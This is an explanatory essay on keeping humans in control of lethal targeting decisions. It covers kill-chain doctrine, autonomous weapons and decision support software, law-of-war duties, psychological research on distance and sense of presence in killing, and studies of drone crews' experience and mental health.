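# Human control of lethal decisions: remote operators, targeting displays and the sense of presence

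## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Military people say a human is in the loop when no attack can happen until a person approves it. Human control becomes a question when machines help choose the targets. A rifleman finds a target, judges what it is and shoots within a few seconds. Modern armed forces divide this work among many people and machines. For example, a drone's camera picks up a vehicle, software classifies it and adds it to a list, an analyst studies the footage, and an officer who may be thousands of kilometres away gives permission to fire.

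Officials often use the phrase "human in the loop" as reassurance. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", in a report reprinted by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. US policy does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, noted that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders keep citing a rule that does not exist. Even when a person approves every attack, the phrase does not specify how much of the work that person has done or checked.

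### One attack, step by step

Military planners separate deliberate targeting, which follows a plan made in advance, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets that appear during an operation. Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain, according to The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial guide to the doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the latest publicly available edition of US targeting doctrine, uses the same sequence.

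Suppose a truck-mounted rocket launcher has just fired from an orchard near a village, and an MQ-9 Reaper is overhead. The Reaper is a remotely piloted aircraft that carries missiles and laser-guided bombs. A pilot and a sensor operator fly it from a ground control station, and a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst often work with them.

1. Find. Someone or something detects a possible target. The sensor operator may notice a flash among the trees, or software may flag the heat of the launch in footage that nobody was watching.
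2. Fix. The team works out where the object is and what it is. In a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), the alliance's targeting doctrine, Italy placed positive identification in this step for dynamic targeting. An analyst can compare the vehicle with pictures of known launchers. An image classifier can make the same comparison and put a label on the screen.
3. Track. The truck drives off and the team has to keep hold of it. Tracking software can keep a box around the truck, but if two similar trucks pass under a bridge together, a person or an algorithm has to settle which one comes out first.
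4. Target. The team decides whether to strike and with what. It checks the rules of engagement and the list of sites that law or policy puts off limits, estimates who else the blast would reach, and asks someone with the authority for approval. Software can produce the blast estimate and recommend the weapon. The approval that makes this a human-in-the-loop attack belongs to this step.
5. Engage. The weapon flies. The crew may hold a laser on the truck until impact, or a missile may steer itself over the last stretch.
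6. Assess. The team looks at what the weapon hit and decides whether to strike again. Here too software can compare images from before and after and propose an answer.

Machines can take part in all six steps, and US policy lets them perform most of the tasks involved without classifying the weapon as autonomous. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) allows a "semi-autonomous" weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to operators, rank the ones already selected, time the shot and home in. The operator must still select the individual target or "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not.

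The required human contribution can shrink to a single act in a long chain, and circumstances may change afterwards. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, and it is unclear whether the swarm may search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

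### In, on and out of the loop

With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself unless a supervising person stops it. If that person hesitates, the attack goes ahead, whereas an operator in the loop who hesitates or loses the radio link prevents it. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes the supervisor's power as a veto with a time limit. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a similar definition based on the operator's ability to override the robot. The usefulness of that ability depends on how many seconds the operator has and what the screen shows in that time.

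Armed forces adopted this arrangement mainly to defend against threats that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from a US advocacy group, lists the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot air defence system among the weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger each time. The Pentagon's directive requires approval from senior officials before anyone develops or fields most autonomous weapons. It waives that review for operator-supervised systems that protect bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people.

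A human out of the loop can neither approve nor veto an attack. The Israeli-made Harpy comes close to a pure example. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. According to *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025), a person instructs the Harpy to attack a radar with a particular signature, and it then searches for up to two hours and attacks without further human intervention.

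The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same words. The Pentagon expressly includes weapons that a supervisor can override, so a Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even with an officer supervising it. Bode applies the term to systems off the loop, which would exclude the Phalanx. Such differences are common, and Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes that the loop terms are not agreed legal classes.

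Real weapons can also fit more than one of these categories. The same article recounts a New York Times investigation of a Russian drone that struck a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, and killed three civilians. According to the investigation, operators directed the drone towards the gas station, and onboard software then chose the specific object to hit, apparently propane tanks. A person therefore selected the target if it was the gas station, but the software selected it if it was the tanks.

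American doctrine may be moving from keeping humans in the loop to putting them on the loop. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not release it. Bloomberg's reporters saw the text and found a new chapter on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, a human initiates them. The Pentagon responded to the report by saying that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

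### Removing the approval and emptying it

Much of the public argument has been about autonomous weapons. The problem is that they attack without anyone having looked at the specific target and agreed to hit it. Instead, a person chooses a target profile in advance, which is a pattern of heat, shape, movement or radar emission for the weapon's sensors to detect. People disagree about whether such instructions can amount to control. Van Diggelen and colleagues think they can when the surroundings are predictable enough, as when a Harpy is used against radars outside cities.

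A decision support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the attack to people. Bode sorts its uses into three kinds, which the rocket launcher can illustrate. Descriptive software gathers footage and sensor readings from many sources onto one map. Predictive software uses patterns in past movements to estimate where the launcher will go next. Prescriptive software recommends a course of action, such as striking this launcher before another. The officer still gives the approval, but with each kind approves something further removed from what a camera recorded. Bode warns that the outputs lack the context people usually need to make sense of human behaviour.

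Human approval can therefore become a formality. An officer who has an hour to review sixty recommendations, for example, has one minute for each. That is enough time to read the summary and perhaps look at one picture, but hardly enough to search for evidence that the software missed. If the officer approves all sixty, every attack will still have had a human in the loop. Bode argues that a person at the end of such a process risks being "ornamental", because the rule that puts the person there takes no account of human needs, skills and frailties, or of how working with a machine changes what people do. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself, is one of the best-documented of these effects.

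An autonomous weapon thus removes human approval, while a decision support system can reduce it to a formality. That is harder to see from outside, and the rules address it less well. The Pentagon's senior review applies to autonomous weapon systems, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which would seem to exempt a program that only gives a person a list. Tan points to the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after anyone aims a weapon, and expects this to strain policies written around the weapon.

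Such software can also strengthen a decision, since an officer without it may have even less to go on. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that they hoped for more of it, such as an automatic check of proposed targets against public maps that would flag oddities for a person to review. Such a check would help only if that person could act on the flag.

Armed forces call the division of labour human-machine teaming, in which people and machines share a task and depend on each other's output. A British defence concept note of 2018 takes the usual approach of dividing tasks according to what humans and machines each do best. The US Army experiments with mixed formations of soldiers, robots and AI in a series of exercises called Project Convergence. Bode, who reviews both, finds this approach too simple. Handing a task to a machine changes the tasks that remain and creates unplanned weaknesses,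 such as the old problem that people are bad at staying vigilant while automation runs. In her view, the power to choose and act arises from the interaction between human and machine, so it belongs wholly to neither. If she is right, it may not be possible to say clearly whether the human or the machine chose the launcher.

### What the law asks of an attacker

Applying the law of war still requires an answer, because the law places its duties on people. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions assigns three of these duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts versions of all three.

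The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the military ones. If an attacker doubts whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires treating that person as one. Van Diggelen and colleagues caution that software that can in principle tell combatants from civilians still has to work amid chaos and deception, where the signs that identify a combatant may change.

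Proportionality applies when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, and the treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

The principle of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

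In the orchard example, the duty of distinction applies mostly at the fix step and proportionality mostly at the target step. The duty of precaution lasts until impact, since a family may walk up to the truck after the officer has approved the strike. An approval that nobody can revoke is hard to reconcile with that duty, whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

### Distance, presence and situation awareness

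People discussing remote warfare often conflate three things that can vary independently. The simplest is the physical distance between the person who fires and the person the weapon hits.

Sense of presence, or telepresence, is a remote operator's feeling of being at the scene the interface shows. Its strength can differ between two people at the same physical distance from the scene. A pilot whose goggles fill their view with the drone's video may feel almost inside the aircraft, while a colleague following the same flight as a dot on a map probably does not.

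Situation awareness is knowing what is going on. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe it, for an operator controlling a machine, as an accurate understanding of the machine's surroundings and activity, and they consider it necessary for real-time control. They extend the idea to include what is ethically and legally significant, such as who would suffer from each course of action. The engineer Mica Endsley's well-known model also includes the ability to predict events in the near future. No single member of a Reaper crew needs to understand the whole situation. Each can understand part of it, provided that they talk to each other and that their knowledge combines into a complete understanding.

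An operator's awareness of a situation can be mistaken, however present the operator feels. A drone pilot wearing goggles may feel intensely present and have no idea who is standing outside the camera's narrow view. An air defence officer at a console of symbols may feel no presence at all, yet know the height, speed and heading of every aircraft within a hundred kilometres. A Reaper crew can watch one courtyard in fine detail for hours from another continent. The worry that remote operators kill too readily is about distance, presence and psychological distance (how remote the person affected feels to the one who acts), while the worry that they hit the wrong people is mostly about awareness. A better picture might help with both problems, or with only one.

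### What the approval contains

Critics who object to keeping a human in the loop in name only call for meaningful human control, which means that people have enough information, time, understanding and authority to make the decision to use force their own. The United States instead requires that its weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the Pentagon kept those words when it revised the directive that year. Tan reports that the American phrase has no agreed definition, that US diplomats defended its vagueness as deliberate in 2016, and that "meaningful human control" is just as ambiguous. The directive is being revised again under a White House order of June 5, 2026. Gallego (2026), a US senator, cited the order in a letter of concern to the defense secretary.

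In the example of the officer and the launcher, the screen shows a truck inside a coloured box, a label that identifies it as hostile, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommended missile. The officer approves the strike. The officer may have studied the footage and concluded that the truck is a launcher, or may have accepted the label and weighed only the risk to the village. Or the officer may have judged nothing about this truck and trusted the system because it had been right often enough before. The log entry is the same in all three cases, so a reviewer can't tell from it what the officer decided.

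## Does distance make killing easier, and does a sense of presence undo it?

There is limited but fairly consistent evidence that people have an inhibition against killing and that distance weakens it. Many people suspect that approving a strike is too easy for an officer on another continent who will not hear the missile land. The evidence is poor for some people's hope that a more immersive interface could restore the inhibition by making operators feel that they are at the scene, and some of it points the other way.

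### Grossman's claim and Marshall's numbers

Dave Grossman, a former US Army Ranger and military psychologist, argued in his 1990s book *On Killing* that most people resist killing another person so strongly that soldiers in battle will usually die before they overcome it. His is the best-known case for this inhibition. Engen (2008), in *Killing for Their Country*, noted that the FBI Academy required the book and that West Point had put it on the curriculum. In Grossman's account, distance is one of several things that can weaken the resistance.

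In passages reproduced on the blog Isegoria, Grossman writes that combatants refuse to fire less often as range increases. Many who met an enemy soldier at close quarters did not shoot. Fewer held back when they could throw a grenade or fire from farther away, and refusals among artillery and high-altitude bomber crews were "extraordinarily rare". He writes that emotional distance also makes killing easier, and that it can come from race, class or a belief in one's own moral superiority. He calls the kind created by equipment mechanical distance, and says that a television screen or thermal sight makes the killing seem unreal, like a video game, and lets the killer deny the victim's humanity.

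Much of Grossman's evidence for this scale has other explanations. He cites the historian John Keegan's remark that edged weapons caused less than one percent of the wounds at the Somme. But soldiers under machine-gun and artillery fire seldom get close enough to use a bayonet, willing or not. Bomber and artillery crews also work in groups and under orders, and Grossman counts groups and authority among the things that overcome resistance to killing.

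The numbers used to support the idea of a resistance to killing come mostly from S. L. A. Marshall, a journalist who worked in the US Army's Historical Section during the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that only 15 to 20 percent of American infantrymen in combat ever fired their weapons. He said he learned this from group interviews with companies that had just been in battle, and he thought the other soldiers held back because of an inner resistance to killing.

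Historians have attacked Marshall's figure since the 1980s. Spiller (1988), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, called it "an invention". Marshall claimed to have interviewed more than 600 companies, but Spiller calculated that at Marshall's own pace this would have taken until well after the war ended. Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, interviewed Frank Brennan, who as a lieutenant had escorted Marshall to front-line bunkers in Korea in 1953. Brennan admired the interviews as a way to reconstruct a fight, but he remembered Marshall taking few notes and said the question of who had fired came up only incidentally. Chambers concluded that the wartime figure was probably a guess.

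Even an accurate count would not establish a resistance to killing. Engen (2011) lists other reasons for holding fire: soldiers may see no target, fear giving away their position or have orders to wait. Canadian reports from the same war criticized the infantry for shooting too much. British and Canadian teams studied how more than 100 rifle companies used their weapons between June 1944 and May 1945, and apparently noticed no general failure to fire. Jordan (2002), who was less critical of Marshall, expected the argument over Marshall's accuracy to stay inconclusive. He thought it more useful to ask why Marshall recorded more firing in Korea, which Jordan credits to changes in organization, not training.

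The more important gap for remote warfare is that Marshall's figure doesn't compare killing at close range with killing from a distance. Even if it were right, it would show only that many riflemen held their fire. Without it, Grossman loses his main evidence for a powerful and universal resistance to killing. Whether distance makes killing easier is a separate question, which researchers can test by varying how far away the victim is.

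### Moving the victim

Stanley Milgram tested how distance from a victim affects people's willingness to hurt him in his obedience experiments of the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give a man electric shocks of increasing strength each time he made a mistake in a memory task. The man was an actor and received no shocks. When he sat in another room, 65 percent of participants went on to the highest setting. When they could also hear his protests through the wall, 62.5 percent did. The share fell to 40 percent when he was in the same room, and to 30 percent when participants had to hold his hand on the shock plate.

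Grossman and his critic Engen emphasize different parts of the same result from these experiments. Having to touch the victim cut obedience by more than half, but almost a third of participants still obeyed. Grossman treats the barrier between participant and victim as a model of physical distance. Engen points to how many people obeyed even while touching the victim, and argues that a resistance that gives way so easily probably does not exist.

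Milgram moved the victim a few metres at most, and each move changed several things at once. Participants in the same room as the victim, for example, could see him suffer, but he could also see them. We therefore cannot tell from his experiments whether sight, touch or the victim's gaze reduced obedience, and we can learn almost nothing from them about distances of miles.

Abraham Rutchick and colleagues (2017) tried to isolate the effect of physical distance. As Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports, they showed 317 university students a machine that appeared to grind up ladybugs, which they had chosen because people find them cute or lucky. They gave each student ten ladybugs in plastic capsules and said to kill at least two and, if the student wished, all ten. Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others operated it from another room, where they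 saw and heard it over a video link. The researchers told half of these remote students that the machine was in the same building and the other half that it was across the country. The machine was fake, and no insects died.

Students who worked remotely killed more ladybugs than students in the room. Believing that the machine was across the country made no significant further difference. This null result can't rule out a small effect of physical distance, but the researchers reasonably concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more. The remote students had live pictures and sound, so a video link was evidently not enough to restore whatever restraint the students in the room felt.

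Researchers have used fake bug grinders to study other influences on killing. In *Evidence that Killing Escalates Within-Subjects in a Bug-Killing Paradigm*, Martens and Kosloff (2012) gave participants two twelve-second killing tasks. Participants who believed the bugs were real put more of them into the grinder the second time, while those who knew the killing was simulated did not. If people behave similarly with human targets, an officer may approve the sixtieth target of the day more easily than the first, regardless of distance from the target.

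Webber (2014), in *The Role of Target "Humanness" on Killing*, varied how human the insects seemed. Across four studies, with somewhat inconsistent results, participants were more willing to kill, killed more and felt less guilt when the insects seemed less human, partly because they found the killing easier to justify. Psychological distance can therefore increase without any change in physical distance.

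### The push and the switch

Alternatively, the mechanism of killing may matter more than the distance. Psychologists have studied this mostly with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever and sends it down a track where it will kill one. Most people approve of pulling the lever. Far fewer approve of pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although the same number of people die. Joshua Greene and colleagues first explained this by dividing dilemmas into personal and impersonal ones. *Forced-choice decision-making in modified trolley dilemma situations* describes the personal kind as involving the immediate application of force and the impersonal kind as more like a remote interaction.

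In 2009 Greene and colleagues tested variations of the footbridge dilemma. About a third of people approved of pushing the man by hand, and about as many approved of pushing him with a pole, without touching him. Around six in ten approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor, and it made little difference whether the switch was on the bridge or far away. Approval seemed to depend on whether the killer's own muscles delivered the force, which Greene calls personal force.

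These are opinions about imaginary cases, and people may act differently in real ones. But they fit the ladybug result, since physical distance mattered least in both. An officer who launches a missile from a bunker two kilometres behind the front uses no more personal force than an officer who launches one from Nevada. If using a button and a screen weakens the inhibition against killing, militaries were weakening it long before they flew drones.

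Drones also make it less clear who is near whom. In *On having very long arms*, Nagel and Waldmann asked people how strong a duty someone has to help those in distress. Participants judged the duty stronger when the agent's means of helping were close to the victims, even when the agent was far away. The experiments concern help, so applying them to harm is speculative, but if the pattern held, people would treat a crew whose aircraft is circling over a village as partly present.

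### What produces a sense of presence

Engineers can change a remote operator's interface, but not the distance between Nevada and a battlefield. They would first need to know whether a given interface makes operators feel present, and psychologists disagree about how to measure that. Bob Witmer and Michael Singer, of the US Army Research Institute, published one of the most widely used presence questionnaires in 1998. People rate on seven-point scales how natural their interactions seemed, how well they could control events and how much the sights and sounds involved them. Mel Slater, a virtual reality researcher, objected that such questions mix a person's feeling of presence with opinions about the equipment.

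Slater later split presence into two illusions. The place illusion is the feeling of being in the place shown, even though you know you are not there. The plausibility illusion is the feeling that the events shown are really happening, even though you know they are not. The place illusion depends mainly on whether the scene responds to your movements as a real place would, for instance when you turn your head or lean over to look behind something. The plausibility illusion depends more on whether the events are believable and whether the characters react to you.

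A drone operator looking at a flat screen may feel no place illusion, but needs no plausibility illusion, because the people on the screen are real and may die. A participant in a virtual reality laboratory may feel strongly that the footbridge is there while knowing that nobody will be hurt.

Researchers also measure heart rate and sweating, on the theory that a person who feels present at a dangerous or distressing scene will react physically. These reactions can be strong. Slater and colleagues restaged Milgram's experiment with a virtual victim, and Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, report one critic's view that even a virtual version could traumatize participants. However, arousal is only indirect evidence of presence, since a frightening text can also raise the pulse.

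In a 2016 meta-analysis of 83 studies, James Cummings and Jeremy Bailenson found that tracking the user's movements, giving each eye its own image and widening the field of view all increased presence more than improving the quality of the picture or sound. Delay reduces presence because it separates a movement from its result. When a headset redraws the scene a moment after the wearer's head turns, the wearer becomes aware of the headset.

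A typical drone surveillance feed is weak on most of these features. It shows a narrow view from above, usually without sound, and a crew on another continent receives it after a satellite delay. The operator steers the camera by hand. A sharper camera could make it much easier for the crew to tell a rifle from a shovel but do little for their sense of presence. The goggles that pilots of small attack drones wear fill more of the pilot's view, but the picture generally moves with the aircraft rather than with the pilot's head.

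A sense of presence would not restore everything that distance removes. Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish (2015) point out in *Making Decisions From a Distance* that people who decide through technology also lack context about the person affected.

### Killing on a virtual footbridge

If presence restores restraint, people in virtual reality should be more reluctant to kill than people who read about the same situation. Several teams have tested something like this with the trolley problem. Pucci and Gagliardi reviewed 29 papers on moral dilemmas in virtual reality, 26 of them empirical, and found the opposite: people in virtual reality generally tend to kill one person to save several.

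The early studies used the lever version, which most people already accept in written surveys. Navarrete and colleagues (2012) put 293 people in a virtual trolley scene, and about 90 percent chose to let one person die to save five, much as in earlier surveys. Patil and colleagues (2014) gave 40 people both written and virtual versions of several similar dilemmas. Participants sacrificed the one person in 95 percent of the virtual cases and 76 percent of the written ones. The gap was wider among those who read the written version first, perhaps because those who began with the virtual version then tried to be consistent. According to *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Patil's virtual reality consisted of 3D graphics on a desktop screen, so it was less immersive than the name suggests.

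Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, studied the footbridge dilemma, where people in written studies are much more reluctant to kill. Participants wore an early Oculus Rift headset that placed them on a virtual bridge behind a large man. After half a minute, a voice warned them of an approaching train, then said that they could push the man onto the tracks to save five people and that the choice was theirs. They had ten seconds to push him with a joystick or do nothing. The people on the tracks shouted for help, and the man shouted if he fell. A separate group read the dilemma and answered whether pushing was morally acceptable and whether they would do it.

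In the first study, with 40 psychology students, 70 percent of the headset group pushed the man. Of the readers, 20 percent called this acceptable and 10 percent said they would do it. The second study, with 60 members of the public, found a similar gap. Later footbridge experiments found a gap in the same direction, but not always of the same size. The table gives the two studies by Francis and colleagues and four later comparisons from the review by Pucci and Gagliardi. One of the four, *Alcohol, empathy, and morality*, used the same virtual scene with people who had drunk alcohol or a placebo.

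| Footbridge experiment | Participants | Pushed in virtual reality | Endorsed pushing on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francis and colleagues, students | 40 | 70% | 20% |
| Francis and colleagues, general public | 60 | 63% | 10% |
| *Alcohol, empathy, and morality*, placebo group | 48 in three groups | 75% | 25% |
| Robotic handle that simulates a push | 40 | 54% | 41% |
| Comparison of pushing with a gesture, pushing group | 82 in all | 53% | 18% |
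| Headset and text, with reasons for the choice | 107 | 43% | 31% |

In both studies by Francis and colleagues, the average heart rate of participants in headsets rose by more than five beats a minute during the dilemma, but fell when they pushed a plain object in the same headset. But what people feel in these scenes does not reliably hold them back. Heart rate did not predict who pushed. Navarrete found that more aroused participants were less likely to sacrifice the one person, while Patil found that they were more likely to.

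Francis and colleagues suggest that virtual reality draws attention to outcomes. In their account, people who read the dilemma think mainly about shoving a man off a bridge, while people on the virtual bridge see and hear five people shouting, and the prospect of watching them die comes to outweigh the wrongness of the push. Some evidence from the 107-person experiment supports this. Participants who had worn the headset explained their choices by talking about the people involved, while those who had read the dilemma talked more about the consequences for themselves.

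Other results fit less well. The participants who used the robotic handle could not see the victims, and more than half of them pushed anyway. In a follow-up to the gesture experiment, researchers made the harm to the five people more vivid in sight and sound. About 64 percent of the 36 participants pushed, compared with 53 percent before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Personal force also had little effect in that research, since people who physically pushed did so about as often as people who only gestured. It did have an effect in a virtual reality experiment with 33 people using headsets at home, where everyone pulled the switch but only 60 percent pushed.

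### Why these results do not settle the matter

Most of these experiments compare acting in a simulation with giving an opinion about the act, rather than strong presence with weak presence. The headset groups had a time limit, a joystick and a voice that suggested the push, whereas the readers answered a question about what is morally acceptable. Francis and colleagues tested whether the joystick mattered by having another 40 students answer written dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard, and found no difference. They did not remove the voice, and Milgram's obedience experiments suggest that it may have led some people to push. By chance, the headset group in the second study also scored higher for psychopathic traits than the readers did, although the scores did not predict who pushed.

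A fairer test would keep the act the same and change only the sense of presence. Three studies in the review by Pucci and Gagliardi come closer to this, and none found that presence made people less willing to cause harm. In an early pilot, a gunman attacked visitors in an art gallery, and participants could save five people by endangering one. Among participants who had to act to save the five, 89 percent did so in a room-sized immersive display and 67 percent did so on a desktop screen, but only 36 people took part in the virtual version. The second study, a pair of driving experiments with 85 and 93 people, found little difference between decisions made in a headset and at a desktop. The third, also about driving, gave 17 people avatars that resembled them and active control of movement. This raised their sense of presence and their arousal but did not significantly raise the number of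 harmful acts.

A deeper problem with using trolley dilemmas here is that presence on the footbridge brings closer both the victim and the five people whom the killing would save, so it can strengthen the case for killing as much as the case against. In a drone strike, the people whom the attack is supposed to protect are often somewhere else, and the screen shows only the target and anyone nearby. More presence would then favour restraint, at least in principle. The ladybug experiment is closer to this situation because nobody visibly benefited from the killing, and the students who were physically in the room killed less. A useful next experiment would add a third group of students who operate the machine from elsewhere through a good headset.

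Presence might also work differently when the person on the screen is an enemy. One experiment in the review asked 60 people to interrogate a terrorist who had hidden bombs. When he was planning another attack, participants in virtual reality used physical torture far more often than those who read the scenario, and used psychological methods less. The two groups did not differ significantly in several other decisions, including whether to use waterboarding or cause the man's death. This is a single small experiment, but it is a reason not to assume that a feeling of closeness produces sympathy, since it may instead make a hated person easier to hate.

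### From insects and students to crews

Killing ladybugs is a poor model of killing people. Caviola and colleagues (2020) found that people place the strongest moral constraints on harming humans for a good end, weaker ones on harming dogs, chimpanzees and pigs, and the weakest on harming objects. Distance could have a smaller or larger effect on a strong inhibition against killing than on a weak one. Researchers in this field are cautious about the comparison too. Martens and Kosloff told the British Psychological Society that results like theirs might help to generate questions about killing and violence in the real world, and bug-killing experiments can do little more than that.

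Virtual humans look more realistic, but participants know they aren't real. Martens and Kosloff's participants stopped escalating when they knew the killing was simulated, so this knowledge can remove an effect altogether. However, Bostyn (2018) cites a 2012 experiment in which people were more willing to hurt others for money in a real situation than in a hypothetical version of it. We therefore can't correct the virtual results by assuming that people are always gentler, or always harsher, when the harm is real.

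Time pressure makes the results even harder to interpret. In a driving simulation that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, 32 drivers had two seconds to avoid five pedestrians. 43 percent steered away when the other path held one pedestrian, and only 62.5 percent did so when it was empty. The drivers who hit the five when the other path was empty almost certainly didn't want to. They looked to the side less during the critical moments and seem to have run out of time. An observer who saw only the outcome might have mistaken this for a moral decision, and could make the same mistake about an operator who fails to call off an attack in its last few seconds.

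Most of the participants were also untrained. The first footbridge study by Francis and colleagues, for example, had 35 women and five men, all from a university's psychology participant pool. A later experiment in the review, with 60 participants, compared paramedics and fire service commanders with untrained people. The professionals pushed the man about as often as the others did, but their heart rates rose less and they regretted the push less. If military training does the same, we could learn little from a crew's calm about how readily it kills. But paramedics train to save lives, while drone crews train to attack people whom their superiors have declared lawful targets, so the two kinds of training may not have the same effect.

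Participants in all of these experiments also encounter the victim only briefly. A Reaper crew may watch a man for days before a strike, see him eat with his family, and keep the camera on his body afterwards. He could feel psychologically closer to them than any stranger on a virtual bridge, even though they are thousands of kilometres away.

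## What does the record of remote drone crews show?

Crews who fly armed drones mostly describe the killing as real, and some find it hard to live with, so the fear that they treat it as a video game looks exaggerated. But feeling close to a scene has not reliably stopped them from misreading it. In Uruzgan in 2010 and Kabul in 2021, Americans watched people for hours over live video, mistook them for attackers and killed civilians. Researchers know much more about how crews feel than about how they decide.

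### The "PlayStation mentality"

Truthdig's *U.N. Official* reported that Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, warned that drones could create a "PlayStation mentality" to killing. In 2010 he and the human rights lawyer Hina Shamsi asked in the Guardian how fighters "far removed from the human consequences of their actions" would value the right to life. Cole and Dobbing quote the passage at the front of *Convenient Killing*, a report on the subject by British peace campaigners.

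Alston and Shamsi asked mostly about commanders and policymakers, not pilots. They asked whether killing would become more attractive than capture, and whether decision-makers would accept weaker intelligence as grounds for a killing, or more civilian deaths. Evidence that pilots suffer doesn't answer these questions, because a government may find remote killing easy to order even if it distresses the crews who carry it out.

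A psychologist writing for the British Psychological Society argued that drone warfare draws on eight mechanisms by which people suspend their moral self-restraint. They include dehumanizing the victim and spreading responsibility over many people, neither of which requires a game-like screen.

Some early researchers compared drone work to gaming and so expected crews to suffer less than other troops. Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers (2025) warn in *A Playstation Mentality to Killing* that this assumption could add to the stigma on pilots who do suffer.

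### What the work is like

Crews of the Reaper and its smaller predecessor, the Predator, spend most of their time watching. Jean Lin Otto, an epidemiologist who studied US Air Force pilots, told the New York Times that drone pilots may look at the same piece of ground for days and "witness the carnage". In remarks quoted in Kelly's *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*, she said that pilots of crewed aircraft leave as soon as possible. Drone crews often stay to inspect the damage.

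*UAV Operators’ Return to Civilian Life* (Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia, 2026) lists several burdens that earlier research found in drone crews outside Ukraine. Operators could come to empathize with an enemy they had watched for a long time. They killed from safety and drove home to their families after the shift, which could make moral distress worse. They often could not tell anyone what they had done at work.

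Drone crews work long, irregular hours. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators for *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (2014). They estimated that a full-time operator sees 30 to 50 hours of wartime imagery a week. Fewer than one in five respondents worked a standard day shift. Almost two thirds changed shifts every one or two months, and 39 percent worked more than 50 hours a week.

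The narrow view and the satellite delay can both hide a bystander. When the camera zooms in on one man, the crew cannot see the street around him. Because the video arrives late, a child who walks into view is already there before the crew sees them.

Analysts, commanders and the troops on the ground can watch the same video as the crew, and they discuss it by radio and in typed chat rooms. A drone operator told Coffee or Die Magazine that there had been "multiple eyes" on every engagement he had been part of.

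Extra viewers are a safeguard only if they judge independently. Suppose each of four viewers has a 30 percent chance of missing a child. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four miss the child is less than 1 percent. But if they are all looking at the same blurred frame, and have all heard over the same channel that the people in it are insurgents, that chance could stay close to 30 percent.

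Long observation can also make a crew overconfident. After six hours, they may feel that they know a man, but the video shows what he did and seldom why. A man loading containers into a car looks much the same from the air whether they hold water or explosives.

### What the health studies measured

Otto and a colleague, Bryant Webber, compared the medical records of all 709 drone pilots and all 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who served in the US Air Force from 2003 to 2011. According to Psychiatric News (2013), they looked at 12 mental health outcomes and found no significant difference in diagnoses, including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression and anxiety. Before adjustment, both groups had lower rates than the Air Force as a whole. Otto had expected the drone pilots to do worse.

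Medical records miss anyone who doesn't seek help, and pilots have a reason not to, since a diagnosis can stop them flying. Chappelle and colleagues instead used an anonymous online questionnaire that asked drone operators how much each of 17 symptoms had bothered them in the past month. Forty-seven people, or 4.3 percent, reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. That is higher than the rate of PTSD diagnoses in drone operators' medical records, which is under 1 percent, but lower than the usual estimates of 10 to 18 percent for troops returning from deployment.

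The true figure could be higher or lower than 4.3 percent. Only 49 percent of the operators replied, and those with symptoms may have been more or less willing to take part. No clinician interviewed them. A quarter had been on combat deployments before they joined drone units, and the questionnaire had no question about which events caused the symptoms.

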